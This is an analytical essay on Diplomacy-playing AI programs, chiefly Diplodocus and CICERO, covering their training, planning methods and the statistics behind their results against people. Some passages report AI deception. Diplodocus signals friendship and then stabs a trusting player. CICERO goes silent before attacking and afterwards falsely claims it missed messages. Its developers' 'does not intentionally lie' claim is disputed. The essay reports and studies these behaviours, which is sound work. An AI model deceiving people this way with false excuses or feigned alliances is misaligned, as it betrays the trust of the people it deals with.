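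n = (2.8 × 28 ÷ 5.7)² ≈ 190 games

The number grows quickly as the gap shrinks, since halving the gap means playing four times as many games.

| True average | Games needed if s is 28 | Games needed if s is 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | about 830 | about 1,230 |
| 20% | about 190 | about 280 |
| 26% | about 45 | about 65 |

A few dozen games can therefore show that a very strong program is better than average, but not that a fairly good one is. Comparing two programs takes more games because both averages are uncertain. If their true averages are 20% and 14.3%, each program needs to play about 380 games.

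These figures are calculated as if every game were an independent trial of the same program, which is rarely true of games against people. The same opponents come back, and they may learn. SearchBot's designers fixed bugs and updated the model during its three months of games, so its 26.6% is an average over several slightly different programs.

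## Tests against people in games without messages

Before CICERO, researchers tested several programs against people in no-press games, where players can't send messages. A program's score in these games depends on how well it moves, how well it predicts the other players, and whether they find it worth working with. The best programs scored close to double par, so a program can do very well against people without negotiating in words. A high score in a game with messages is therefore weak evidence of negotiating skill.

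### Imitating human moves

DipNet, which Paquette and colleagues built in 2019, learned from 156,468 human games to predict the orders a player would give. It predicted the next unit's order correctly 61.3% of the time when shown the orders the player had already written that turn, and a power's complete set of orders 23.5% of the time. It won 28.9% of 208 games outright when playing alone against six copies of Albert, the best hand-written program at the time.

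Paquette and colleagues tested DipNet only against other programs, so it has no human ranking from 2019. The limited evidence suggests that people found it easy to beat. In the forum thread *AI bots on webDiplomacy* (2019), an experienced no-press player called Tugster reported three solo wins in three games against the site's new bots, apparently a version of DipNet. The bots kept attacking their nearest neighbor while Tugster passed 14 or 15 centers. Three games from one player are weak evidence, but DipNet also did badly in a better test the following year.

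### SearchBot on webDiplomacy

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* describes how SearchBot added planning to an imitation agent trained on 46,148 games. Each turn, SearchBot used the imitation agent to list the orders each player was most likely to give, then simulated the turn hundreds or thousands of times. After each simulation, it shifted the simulated players' choices toward orders that would have worked out better for them. It judged the results by having the imitation agent play two or three more turns and then estimating every player's final score. In games with 24-hour turns, this process took about 20 minutes per turn.

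SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, winning 16 alone, drawing 43 and losing 57. Its average score of 26.6% gave it a Ghost-Rating of 183.4, which ranked it 17th of the site's 901 no-press players.

A good average against strangers could hide weaknesses that a determined opponent would find. SearchBot's designers therefore invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for them. In each game, one of them played against six copies of a program. Over 35 games per program, their average score was 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against SearchBot's imitation agent without planning, and 5.7% against SearchBot itself. They scored nothing against SearchBot except as France.

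The human players faced SearchBot last, so practice should have helped them. But six copies of one program may also play in compatible ways that put a newcomer at a disadvantage, as happened with DORA. SearchBot probably had weaknesses that 35 games were too few to reveal. A program trained to exploit a faster imitation of SearchBot averaged at least 42% against it, although the original was almost certainly harder to exploit.

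Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of the webDiplomacy games and scored them from 2 to 10 out of 10. In one, SearchBot played Russia and seemed to signal an alliance with Turkey through its orders, which impressed Goff. Later it built a fleet in Sevastopol, on the Black Sea, where an army would have been more useful and would not have alarmed Turkey. In the game that scored 2, SearchBot played France and kept attacking Germany when it needed to help Italy stop another player's solo win.

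The designers had noticed the same problem in other endgames. They suggest that when players have many units, SearchBot's short list of likely orders may not include any that would stop the leader. SearchBot may also have been unable to predict how players would react to being attacked, because it saw only the board and the most recent orders.

### How Diplodocus stayed close to human play

Diplodocus, the strongest no-press program that Meta tested before CICERO, combined self-play with human-regularized planning. Bakhtin and colleagues had it value a way of playing as follows:

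value = expected score − λ × distance from human play

The distance is a standard measure of how much the program's probabilities for each possible set of orders differ from those of an imitation agent. The penalty is this distance multiplied by a number, λ (lambda). If the program settles on a set of orders that people would choose one time in a thousand, the distance is about 6.9. The penalty is then 69 percentage points of score when λ is 0.1, which practically rules the orders out, and less than a tenth of a point when λ is 0.0001.

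Diplodocus planned with a range of possible λ values for each player, from 0.0001 to 0.1. Players with higher values would stick closely to human habits, while those with lower values would mostly pursue points. It then chose its own orders with λ at 0.0001. This let it account for human habits in its neighbors while choosing orders they might not expect. On the first turn, it raised λ to 0.01 to make its openings more varied and more human.

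This also changed what the program learned from self-play. DORA trained against copies of itself that had no ties to human habits, while Diplodocus trained against copies that were penalized for departing from those habits. Diplodocus had two versions, Diplodocus-High, which trained with λ at 0.01 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low, which trained with λ at 0.0001 or 0.1.

### The 200-game tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested both versions, along with DORA and a program called BRBot, in a tournament against people. BRBot had trained to score as many points as possible against opponents who played exactly like the imitation agent, with no penalty on its own moves. Each program played 50 games, always against six people.

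The 62 participants came from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. The site's sign-up notice, *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open*, offered roughly $15 an hour and was aimed particularly at experienced no-press players. Because they were paid by the hour, players had no financial reason to collude. They had five minutes a turn. They knew that every game included a program, but all seven players were anonymous, which made the program harder to identify and attack.

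The table shows the four programs' results. The ranks are by Elo among the 43 participants, human or program, who played at least five games.

| Program | Tie to human play in training | Rank | Elo | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Moderate or strong penalty | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Very weak or strong penalty | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 |
| BRBot | Opponents imitate people; no penalty on itself | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 |
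| DORA | None | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 |

The person in second place averaged 25% over 13 games. Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus, but one played two games and the other only one. Across all 200 games, the human players averaged about 13%.

Both versions of Diplodocus scored about three standard errors above par, so they were very probably better than the average participant. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament could not show that either version was better than the best people. The results also don't establish whether Diplodocus is stronger than BRBot. The four-point gap between BRBot and Diplodocus-High is smaller than its standard error of nearly six points, and reliably detecting a gap that size would take roughly 770 games per program.

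The games were not fully independent either, because 62 people filled 1,200 seats, an average of 19 each, and one person played 57 games. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. This probably had little effect on the rankings, since everyone at the table faced the same end date, but the programs had trained for longer games.

DORA's low score fits the idea that a program needs some tie to human play, but DORA and Diplodocus also differed in starting point and planning method. DNVI is a closer comparison because it started from human games, as Diplodocus did, but then trained by self-play without a penalty for departing from human play. DNVI did not play in the human tournament. In a mixed pool of programs, it scored 15%, while Diplodocus-High scored 28%, Diplodocus-Low 29% and BRBot 18%, all with standard errors of about one point. Starting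 from human play was evidently not enough, because DNVI drifted away from it during training. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting human moves well.

The pool probably favored Diplodocus, though. Five of its eight standard opponents used the same kind of human-regularized planning, so they played much like the opponents Diplodocus was trained to face. The original SearchBot scored only 7% in this pool, half of par, although it had scored nearly double par against people on webDiplomacy. Results against programs are a poor substitute for the human tournament, although they are much more precise and much easier to get. *DipLLM* tested its newer no-press program only against other programs.

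### Making friends through orders

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players to review tournament games without knowing which program was which. Each expert saw seven games by each program. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three chose one as the program they would most like to work with.

The experts agreed much less about how well Diplodocus cooperated. One thought Diplodocus-High made little effort to cooperate, while another praised it for matching other players' support and signaling as people do. One expert called Diplodocus-Low's cooperation "pretty good" and another called it "poor." The experts reviewed different games, which may explain some of the disagreement. The expert who praised Diplodocus-High's signaling also noticed that it would commit to an alliance whether or not the other player wanted it.

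BRBot had a different problem. It offered support to nearly everyone, so, as one expert pointed out, its offers conveyed nothing. A player who saw BRBot make the same offer to all its neighbors had no reason to feel singled out. To signal well in a no-press game, a program must be selective and predict how a particular person will read its orders.

Diplodocus could signal cooperation through its moves well enough to win an expert's trust. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behavior, includes Markus Zijlstra's memories of playing Diplodocus. Zijlstra is an expert Diplomacy player and an author of the CICERO paper. In one game he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home centers, which no-press players would often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which are of little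 use against a mostly inland country like Austria, and repeatedly supported his units where they needed no help. Zijlstra read this as "I want to work with you". He started cooperating and left himself slightly open, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

The program's design makes it doubtful that this was a planned deception. Diplodocus planned afresh each turn, looking one turn ahead, and saw only the current and previous positions and the latest orders. It had no record of having supported Zijlstra a few years earlier. More likely, it rated supporting him as the best option while he was well defended and attacking him as the best option once he wasn't. One of the expert reviewers had noticed Diplodocus-Low reconsidering its alliances every turn. Self-play could still have favored supporting a player and then attacking him, because that sequence tends to work.

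Zijlstra also describes strategies that relied on how people would react. As Germany, usually a land power, Diplodocus built mainly fleets and moved on Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they saw no threat in a German navy. As England, it once abandoned its whole homeland, which left it unable to build new units, but later recaptured the territory and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra now fights harder for safe areas such as Scandinavia when he is under attack, but still considers the full German opening too risky.

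These are one player's recollections, published four years after the tournament in a collection that asked for surprising stories. Zijlstra had also worked with Meta on CICERO. The recollections are good evidence that Diplodocus could gain a person's cooperation through moves alone, but they don't show how often it did.

### What orders cannot promise

Messages greatly affect how people cooperate. Paquette and colleagues counted how often players supported another power's unit and how often that support changed the outcome of an attack or defense.

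| Human games | Share of support orders given to another power | Share of those that changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| Public messages only | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| Private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |

People helped one another about as often with private messages as without them, but their help was three times as likely to be effective. Some of the difference must come from silent players using support as a signal. The support that Diplodocus gave Zijlstra's units would count as ineffective here, although it did what a friendly message would have done. Players who can talk can also agree on which unit will move and which will support it, while silent players have to guess.

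A support order also differs from a promise because it uses up a unit's move, and everyone can see it. A player can make a promise without giving up a move, and the promise is about a future action, so the listener has to decide whether to believe it. No-press games don't test that judgment, or whether a program can talk an angry neighbor out of an attack.

Goff raised this problem after a game in which SearchBot, playing Austria, was attacked from the start. He wrote that luck largely decides who is attacked early in no-press games, whereas players have a lot of control over this in games with messages. He thought SearchBot's tactics were good enough once it had a decent start, but wondered whether it would get one when the other players could talk. Bakhtin and colleagues later provided a partial test when they entered Diplodocus-High as a silent player in simulated games against programs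 that could send messages.

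## How CICERO learned from webDiplomacy games and was tested on the same site

CICERO added conversation to the kind of planning that Diplodocus used in no-press games. Its dialogue model writes messages, and its planner chooses moves. Both learned from games on webDiplomacy, where CICERO later scored about twice the human average in forty anonymous games. That result may apply less to other players if CICERO relied on habits particular to that site's players.

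### Labeling messages with intents

webDiplomacy gave Meta the records of 125,261 games. In 40,408 of them the players had exchanged messages, 12,901,662 in all. Bakhtin and colleagues took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which had already learned from general internet text, and trained it further on these messages. It learned to predict what one player would write to another, given the board, recent orders, the sender's conversations so far, the length of the turns and the sender's rating.

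A model trained only in this way writes messages that a player might plausibly send, whether or not they suit CICERO's plans. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore gave the model an intent for each message: the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make if no more messages followed. If the intent is for CICERO to move into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

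The messages from past games weren't labeled with the players' intents, and the orders players later gave were an unreliable substitute. A player who promised to support an attack on Holland may have been lying or changed plans two messages later. Labeling such a promise with the player's orders would have taught the model to make promises that contradicted its plans.

Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe how they labeled messages with intents in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. They had no record of who had lied, so they used a language model to estimate how likely the next turn's conversation was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained a second model on the remaining "truthful" turns to predict players' orders from their conversations. For each message, they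 gave this model the conversation up to that point, plus an invented exchange in which both players confirmed that they had entered "those orders". They used the orders it predicted as the message's intent.

On 194 messages that the researchers labeled by hand, the predicted orders matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version. Of that 20-point gain, ten points came from starting with a model already trained on Diplomacy conversation, six from the invented agreement, and only the last four, or about eight messages, from dropping the suspected lies. The researchers used the truthful subset to train only the labeling model. They trained the dialogue model on the whole collection, which presumably included many lies, each labeled with the moves it appeared to promise.

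Two expert players, both authors of the CICERO paper, then rated messages in 126 situations without knowing which version had written them.

| Information given to the dialogue model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intents (CICERO) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

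Information about the board did most to prevent messages about impossible positions, while intents did most to keep messages consistent with the plan. These ratings don't show how much intents helped CICERO win. CICERO's developers, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, acknowledged that they had not tested that effect in human experiments.

### Planning around what people would do

The planner starts from an imitation model, which predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversation. On its own, this model is easy to trick. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the model, playing England, gives a 94% probability to convoying an army to Norway. Russia then writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had agreed to nothing, but the model now gives an 85% probability to convoying the army to Belgium, which is what Russia wants. People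 in the training games rarely wrote such thanks without a real agreement, so the model treats the thanks as evidence of one.

CICERO corrects for this with the same human-regularized planning that Diplodocus used. It predicts that player *i* will try to maximize:

U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_i is the player's policy, the probability of each possible set of orders, and π_−i is everyone else's policies. The player's expected score is u_i, and the imitation model's prediction is τ_i. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy is from human play. Unlike in Diplodocus, τ_i depends on what the players have said to each other.

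The planner adjusts its predictions for the players over many rounds. In each round, the probability it gives to a set of orders *a* is proportional to:

τ_i(a) × e^(Q_i(a)/λ)

Q_i(a) is the average score player i would earn by playing orders a against the other players' predicted moves. Suppose the conversation suggests a 90% chance that Germany will keep a promise and a 10% chance that it will attack, but attacking would raise Germany's expected score by five percentage points. The predicted chance of an attack then depends heavily on λ.

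| λ | Predicted chance that Germany attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% |
| 0.03 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.001 | Practically 100% |

As with Diplodocus, a large λ keeps the prediction close to human habits, while a small one gives more weight to scoring points. Tests in no-press games suggest that combining the two works well. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), planning with λ at 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and played much better. With λ at 0.001, it played at least as well as planning without any penalty and predicted human moves far better.

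Like Diplodocus, CICERO plans with a range of λ values. It uses six, from 0.001 to 0.3. It gives a promise less weight when the other player would gain by breaking it, and it doesn't try to classify messages as true or false.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which CICERO, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw from the English Channel, and pulls back its own fleet. If England answers that it cannot trust France, CICERO predicts an attack and moves against Edinburgh. If England agrees but asks France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, CICERO pulls back the fleet but leaves the armies in place, because moving them would expose it to attack.

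CICERO makes a separate prediction for each of the other six players, using only its conversation with that player. Otherwise it might predict that France would react to a secret deal between CICERO and Austria. It then combines the six predictions, allowing for the likelihood that other players have made deals outside its own conversations.

Finally, CICERO chooses the orders with the highest value of:

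expected score + 0.003 × log τ(a)

The second term lowers CICERO's score for a set of orders by about two percentage points if people would choose those orders one time in a thousand after the same conversation. This penalty makes CICERO keep its promises when two moves are about equally good, but not when breaking them would gain it a lot.

The expected scores came from self-play, because the outcomes of about 100,000 human games were too few and too noisy to estimate each position's value. The copies of the program played without messages, since simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. As in Diplodocus's training, a penalty kept their moves close to those of webDiplomacy's players, but CICERO's penalty also took into account how allies tend to coordinate their orders.

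### Honest about this turn

When CICERO writes to a player, the intent includes the orders CICERO currently plans to give. It also includes orders for the recipient, and CICERO chooses the ones that would help it most from those the recipient might plausibly accept. CICERO recalculates its plans whenever it sends or receives a message, and submits its latest plan at the end of the turn.

Several filters then check each draft. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted or badly written ones, look for nonsense. Together they rejected 53% of drafts in the league games. Another filter rejects messages that would make CICERO's planned orders seem less likely. It caught 65% of the contradictions in a test set that contained only 20. A third filter helps keep CICERO from telling a neighbor exactly where it is about to attack. It estimates how eight drafts would affect the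 recipient's moves and discards the worst three if the differences are large enough.

Zijlstra writes in Dharna and colleagues' collection that Meta had a practical reason to make CICERO mostly honest, because frequent liars lose other players' trust. CICERO's developers, answering as MetaAI_Official, said that CICERO might change its mind but "does not intentionally lie". *AI Deception* (2023) disputes the claim about lying, using messages from CICERO's games.

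The design supports only a narrow claim of honesty. CICERO bases messages about its own orders for the current turn on what it plans at that moment. Its intents for later turns come from a model of what people would talk about, so a promise about next year need not reflect any plan. CICERO can also change its orders after making a promise, and the design doesn't require it to tell the other player.

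Zijlstra recalls that CICERO would also stop writing to a player it was about to attack, because the value filter would reject every honest draft. Brown and colleagues write that this filter discards only three drafts in eight, so the others probably failed different checks.

On the next turn, CICERO often apologized for not having seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it learned this excuse from the old games, where people often used it after going silent. The excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as CICERO didn't repeat it to the same person. Intents don't keep such a statement true, because they describe planned moves and the excuse is about the previous turn.

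### Fitting CICERO to its opponents

CICERO's designers tried to make it write like a strong webDiplomacy player rather than an average one. They divided players into five roughly equal groups by rating, and during games they always told the dialogue model that it was writing for someone in the top group. Diplomacy experts also wrote a set of opening messages for the model to use as examples. At the start of a game, when there was no conversation to continue, the program added two of them to the model's input as if CICERO had already sent them to other players. In one of the expert messages, Austria offers Germany a deal to keep Tyrolia and Bohemia as demilitarized zones ("DMZs"). In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of opening messages, judges preferred the one written with such examples 73% of the time.

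Like Diplodocus, CICERO also stayed closer to human play on the first turn, when it multiplied its λ values by ten.

Blitz required more changes because CICERO took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, and people could send new ones faster than that. Its designers therefore gave each of the six conversations its own machine and let only the person in that conversation interrupt CICERO's writing. As a result, CICERO might send a message that didn't account for something another player had just said.

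The old games were also a poor guide to how often CICERO should send messages. The top 5% of webDiplomacy players sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player, so a program that copied the average would have missed chances to cooperate. CICERO's designers programmed it to try to message every player at the start of each turn in the first two years of the game, and to message a player whenever it planned to support them or attack a common enemy with them.

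Some of this preparation would help CICERO on any site. Writing to a potential ally is useful wherever people play Diplomacy, and nothing suggests that the experts' opening messages would work only on webDiplomacy. The predictions of how people respond to messages are much more closely tied to webDiplomacy.

### The same players on both sides of the test

CICERO is unlikely to have got its results by repeating remembered answers from its training games, even though it was tested on the site they came from. Its opponents were live people who replied to what it had just written, so remembering an old conversation would be little use once the other player said something different. A few turns of seven players' orders also usually lead to a position that no earlier game contained.

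CICERO's training data may have included earlier games played by some of its league opponents. Neither the CICERO paper nor its supplement mentions excluding such games. webDiplomacy removed identifying information before giving Meta the records, so Meta could not easily have found those games, although the site might have been able to.

This overlap probably mattered little. The dialogue model was given a player's rating but not their name, and usernames were hidden during the league games. To exploit someone's past habits, CICERO would have had to recognize that person's style from a few short messages. Even without any league member's old games, the training data would still have included tens of thousands of games by people with similar habits.

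In Meta's account of one example game, CICERO plays Austria and tells Italy that "you could always lepanto". The Lepanto is players' name for an opening in which Italy carries an army by sea to attack Turkey. CICERO could suggest the plan in one word because the other player knew the term too.

The planner also depends on how often players in a community keep their promises. In the example with Germany, the 90% chance that it would keep its promise came from how webDiplomacy players had behaved after similar conversations. Suppose players elsewhere keep such promises only half the time. With λ at 0.03, a planner using that rate would predict an attack with 84% probability, while one using webDiplomacy's rate would predict 37%. With λ at 0.001, both would predict an attack with almost 100% probability. CICERO's planning could therefore protect it from the more obvious betrayals in an unfamiliar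 community, but it would misjudge many close decisions.

The league also differed somewhat from the training data. The old games included other turn lengths, so CICERO had to adapt to some extent. In a discussion between edwardzachary785, Specialist-Regret241 and MetaAI_Official, one of CICERO's developers said that members of the online Diplomacy community had designed the league and that both new and experienced players took part. Another developer credited Zijlstra with a major role in organizing it. Specialist-Regret241, who had played against CICERO three times, called the format "very new" and "very niche".

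But CICERO's designers also had a chance to prepare for this particular league. Before the final version entered, they collected 1,457 messages from ten league games and had experts mark the nonsense to test the filters. They report considering performance on a test set when they chose the filters' settings, so the league may have influenced those settings. This would have helped CICERO avoid sending nonsense, but it wouldn't have taught it how to beat particular opponents.

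### Why human data was needed

Bakhtin and colleagues have a strong reason for training on human games. Self-play left DORA with habits that people didn't share, and messages make that problem worse because copies of a program can develop a private language that works well between them. Self-play alone couldn't teach a program the terms people use, such as "lepanto" for an attack on Turkey.

Programs can learn some kinds of cooperation without human data. Brown and colleagues mention research on Overcooked, a cooking game in which programs learned to work well with people by training with a varied set of other programs. They argue that this approach cannot cover language, which is too varied because almost any word could have meant almost anything. That seems right for conversation, although a program might still learn some general lessons about cooperation without human examples.

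The argument justifies training on webDiplomacy's games, but it also suggests a limit to what the league could show. If a program cannot work out people's conventions for itself, learning one community's conventions may not prepare it for another's. A person who has played only on webDiplomacy might also struggle at first in a café game, so it would be unfair to expect CICERO to do equally well everywhere.

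### The missing test

A better test would be to enter the same CICERO, without further training, in a community with different conventions and compare its results with those of good webDiplomacy players who were also new there. If CICERO's score fell much further than theirs, that would suggest it had relied more than they had on familiar habits. Training it on some games from that community and testing it again would show whether learning the new conventions was enough to fix the problem.

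Longer negotiations would be a different test for CICERO. According to MetaAI_Official, its developers first aimed for games with 24-hour turns but switched to five-minute turns because a single slow game can take months. They expected people in slow games to send about as many messages, but much longer ones, and to have more time to question CICERO's mistakes. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) studied 249 slower games from two online platforms where a season lasted nine days on average. More than half of the messages with at least one full sentence had five or more sentences.

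Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure in blitz games helped CICERO's errors go unnoticed. But slower games would also give CICERO more time to plan. To save time in blitz, its designers left later turns out of the planning and let messages go out with slightly old information about other conversations. They could have relaxed both shortcuts in slower games, so it is uncertain how much CICERO's score would have changed, even if longer conversations are harder overall.

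The number of games needed is a serious obstacle. A few dozen might be enough to show that CICERO still scored above average, but detecting a fall in its score from 26% to 20% would take several hundred in each setting.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues came closest to such a test in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They recruited players through Diplomacy forums on Discord and Reddit and allowed ten minutes a turn. They also told the players that a program was taking part, so a change in how people treated CICERO could have come from that knowledge as easily as from the new setting.

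## CICERO's forty anonymous games against people

CICERO played 40 league games on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022, each against six people. It faced 82 different opponents, spent 72 hours playing and sent 5,277 messages. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it averaged 25.8% of the points, above the 14.3% an average player would get. The other players did not know a program was in their game.

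### A league a few weeks old

The league was almost certainly Blitz Press, which Markus Zijlstra and Karthik Konath, who both co-wrote the CICERO paper, had started in early July. That fall, Zijlstra introduced the format to other hobbyists in the magazine Diplomacy World (2022), without mentioning a program. He wrote that the league's chat server had over 200 members, who had played more than 50 games in two and a half months. CICERO's forty games were therefore probably a large share of the league's total.

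Players had five minutes to negotiate before each set of moves, and one minute for retreats and builds. The games ended after 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring. According to Zijlstra, some people who hadn't tried the format assumed it left no time for real negotiation. He answered that players who type can keep several conversations going at once, while players at a table have to finish one before starting the next.

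The format changed how people played. Zijlstra called the games "exceptionally stab-heavy", whereas long alliances dominate many other formats. He attributed this to the early finish and the scoring, and added that anonymous players can stab without worrying about the next game. But blitz has precedents, since Zijlstra modeled it on European face-to-face tournaments, which usually stop after 1907 and also reward the leader.

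The blogger Zvi thought the fixed end date helped CICERO, because a known ending changes how people play the years before it. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that CICERO handles endgames well and would have gained from a later finish, such as 1910. All 40 games had the same end date, so the results can't show who was right.

The strength of the opposition is also hard to judge, because both new and experienced players took part. In the discussion with MetaAI_Official, Specialist-Regret241, a self-described weak player, reported doing better than CICERO in two games out of three. Specialist-Regret241 thought that nobody in the league was a top player, but then remembered some "pretty good" players who had helped with playtesting and design. It is unclear whether they had helped with the league or with CICERO. If it was CICERO, they may have known that a program was taking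 part.

### What the players knew

webDiplomacy tells its users that the site takes part in AI research and that some kinds of game include AI players. Nobody told the league's players that CICERO was in a particular game, and usernames stayed hidden until the game was over.

Bakhtin and colleagues did not tell the other players about CICERO, for two reasons. They wanted to find out whether it could pass as a person. They also expected that players who knew about it would try to identify it, as some had in earlier no-press games, and would then favor it or refuse to work with it. Either reaction would have affected CICERO's score.

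After the experiment, the researchers told all the participants that they had played with CICERO, asked for permission to publish their conversations with it, and offered them ways to get in touch.

The secrecy was a sensible choice for comparing CICERO with people, since every player got the same initial trust. But CICERO scored its 25.8% against opponents who took it for a person, and a program that disclosed it was one might score higher or lower.

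### Where CICERO ranked

The supplement to the CICERO paper lists the average score and number of games for everyone who played with CICERO. Nine people had higher average scores than CICERO, but six of them had played only one game with it. CICERO's rank therefore depends on how many games a player must have played to be counted.

| Minimum games | Players, including CICERO | CICERO's rank | Position from the top |
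|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 10th | 12.0% |
| 2 | 46 | 4th | 8.7% |
| 3 | 34 | 3rd | 8.8% |
| 4 | 24 | 3rd | 12.5% |
| 5 | 19 | 2nd | 10.5% |

Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, which is the second row. This is only just true, since fifth place would have fallen outside the top 10%. Leaving out people who played a single game is reasonable, but CICERO falls slightly outside the top 10% in three of the five rows.

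The ranking also slightly favors CICERO because it covers only games CICERO played. Every person in it had CICERO as one of their six opponents, while CICERO never played against itself, so the people averaged 12.4% instead of 14.3%. The next person among those with at least five games averaged 24.5% over six games, and adding back even the roughly two points lost this way would put that person ahead of CICERO.

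CICERO also came first in an eight-game tournament that was part of the league. The 21 entrants could each play up to six games, and the organizers ranked them by the average of their best three. This rule favors entrants who play more games. Suppose a player has an even chance of scoring 40% or nothing in each game. The player's average is 20%, but the best three games out of six will average about 34%.

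Only six entrants played at least five games. If every table was full, at least ten of the others played just one or two, so they had fewer than three results to count. The tournament games were presumably also among CICERO's 40, in which case the win isn't separate evidence of its strength.

### More than double

The most quoted result is that CICERO scored more than double the average of its human opponents. This sounds like a comparison of two measurements, but the second follows from the first. The seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%, so the six people at CICERO's table shared whatever it didn't get:

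(100 − 25.8) ÷ 6 = 12.4

Any player who averaged 25.8% in this league would have opponents averaging 12.4%. A high score affects this comparison twice, because it raises CICERO's average and lowers its opponents'. CICERO's average was 1.8 times par, which doesn't depend on CICERO's results.

By the same arithmetic, if CICERO's average is x, its opponents average (100 − x)/6, so x is more than double their average only when it is above 25. CICERO's average was less than one point above 25.

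According to the list of players, people filled 240 seats in CICERO's games. Eighteen regulars, who each played at least five games with it, filled 129 of those seats and had an average score of 14.4%, slightly above the 14.3% that an equal split among seven players would give. The other 64 people filled 111 seats and averaged about 10%, so the above-average scores of both CICERO and the regulars came at the expense of these occasional players.

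CICERO scored far more than the regulars as a group, not just the occasional players. But the regulars' scores ranged from 2.7% to 35.1%, and some of the weaker regulars may have been nearly as easy to beat as the newcomers. The averages don't show how CICERO would do in a game with six of the stronger regulars.

### The margin of error

The paper gives the 25.8% without a margin of error. One of the simulated blitz games' results allows a rough estimate. A version of CICERO with a weaker value function also averaged 25.8% when it played against six imitation agents, with a reported margin of 1.5 points over 280 games. If that margin is a standard error, single-game scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 × √280, or about 25 points. Over 40 games, the standard error would then be:

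25 ÷ √40 ≈ 4 points

People may produce more varied games than imitation agents do, so the true standard error could be higher. With an average score of 25.8%, it could be at most 6.9 points, which would require every game to end with CICERO either winning solo or scoring nothing. Most games end without a solo, so four or five points seems realistic.

CICERO averaged 25.8% in this league, with a standard error of four points, so its true average was probably between 18% and 34%. It was very probably better than the average player, because par is nearly three standard errors below its score. The odds that it was more than twice as good as its opponents are close to even, because the 25% needed for that is only a fifth of a standard error below its score.

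The player who averaged 35.1% played 11 games. If that person's scores varied as much as CICERO's, the nine-point gap between their averages has a standard error of over eight points. The league results therefore can't establish that this person was stronger than CICERO, or that CICERO was stronger than the regulars a few places below it.

The powers differ in difficulty, but if CICERO's were assigned at random, luck in the assignment would typically have shifted its average over 40 games by only about 0.4 points. Repeated opponents are a bigger concern, though their effect is harder to measure. The 18 regulars among the 82 players filled more than half the human seats, so a few people who were unusually easy or hard for CICERO to work with could have noticeably changed its score.

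### Passing as a person

Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO passed as a human player in all 40 games. They found no in-game message that suggested a player thought CICERO was an AI. In a chat after one game, a player said that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but the other players never identified CICERO as an AI.

Passing as a human in these games is impressive for a 2022 language model, though the test was much easier than "passed as a human" might suggest. In a Turing test, a judge talks to someone to decide whether they are a person. The league's players were busy with a game and had no such task. A player who became suspicious also had little reason to tell CICERO.

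Each opponent saw little of CICERO's writing. It sent an average of 132 messages per game, or 22 to each opponent. Over the 16 negotiation turns of a full game, that is between one and two messages per opponent per turn. Most people in the league were also writing to five other players at the same time.

CICERO still made mistakes that a careful reader might have questioned. In a test game with one of the paper's authors, it played Austria and asked Italy to move an army from Apulia to Venice. Later it told Italy that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". Italy replied that CICERO had suggested the move, and that Venice would hold. CICERO answered cheerfully that all was well.

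Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that such mistakes went unnoticed partly because of the time pressure and partly because people sometimes make similar ones. A person holding six conversations in five minutes could easily forget what they had told Italy. CICERO also tended to refer to other players as "he", which may have helped it blend in. It had learned this from messages in which 75% of the pronouns were masculine and 1% feminine.

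The league therefore shows that, in fast games, people didn't spontaneously notice that CICERO was a program. It doesn't show how many would have identified it if asked. The researchers could easily have asked players to guess, but only after the last game, because asking earlier would have alerted them to the program.

### Limits the designers acknowledged

CICERO's designers were fairly open about its weaknesses. Despite its filters, it sometimes sent messages that misdescribed the board, contradicted its own plans or made little strategic sense. They also listed several things human negotiators do that CICERO could not do deliberately.

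CICERO's most important limitation was that it modeled how a conversation would affect the players' moves on the current turn, but not how it would affect their relationship later in the game. A person might give a neighbor a useful warning in 1902 in the hope of getting help in 1905. CICERO might send the same warning because people in its training games had sent such warnings, but it could not calculate the later value of the goodwill.

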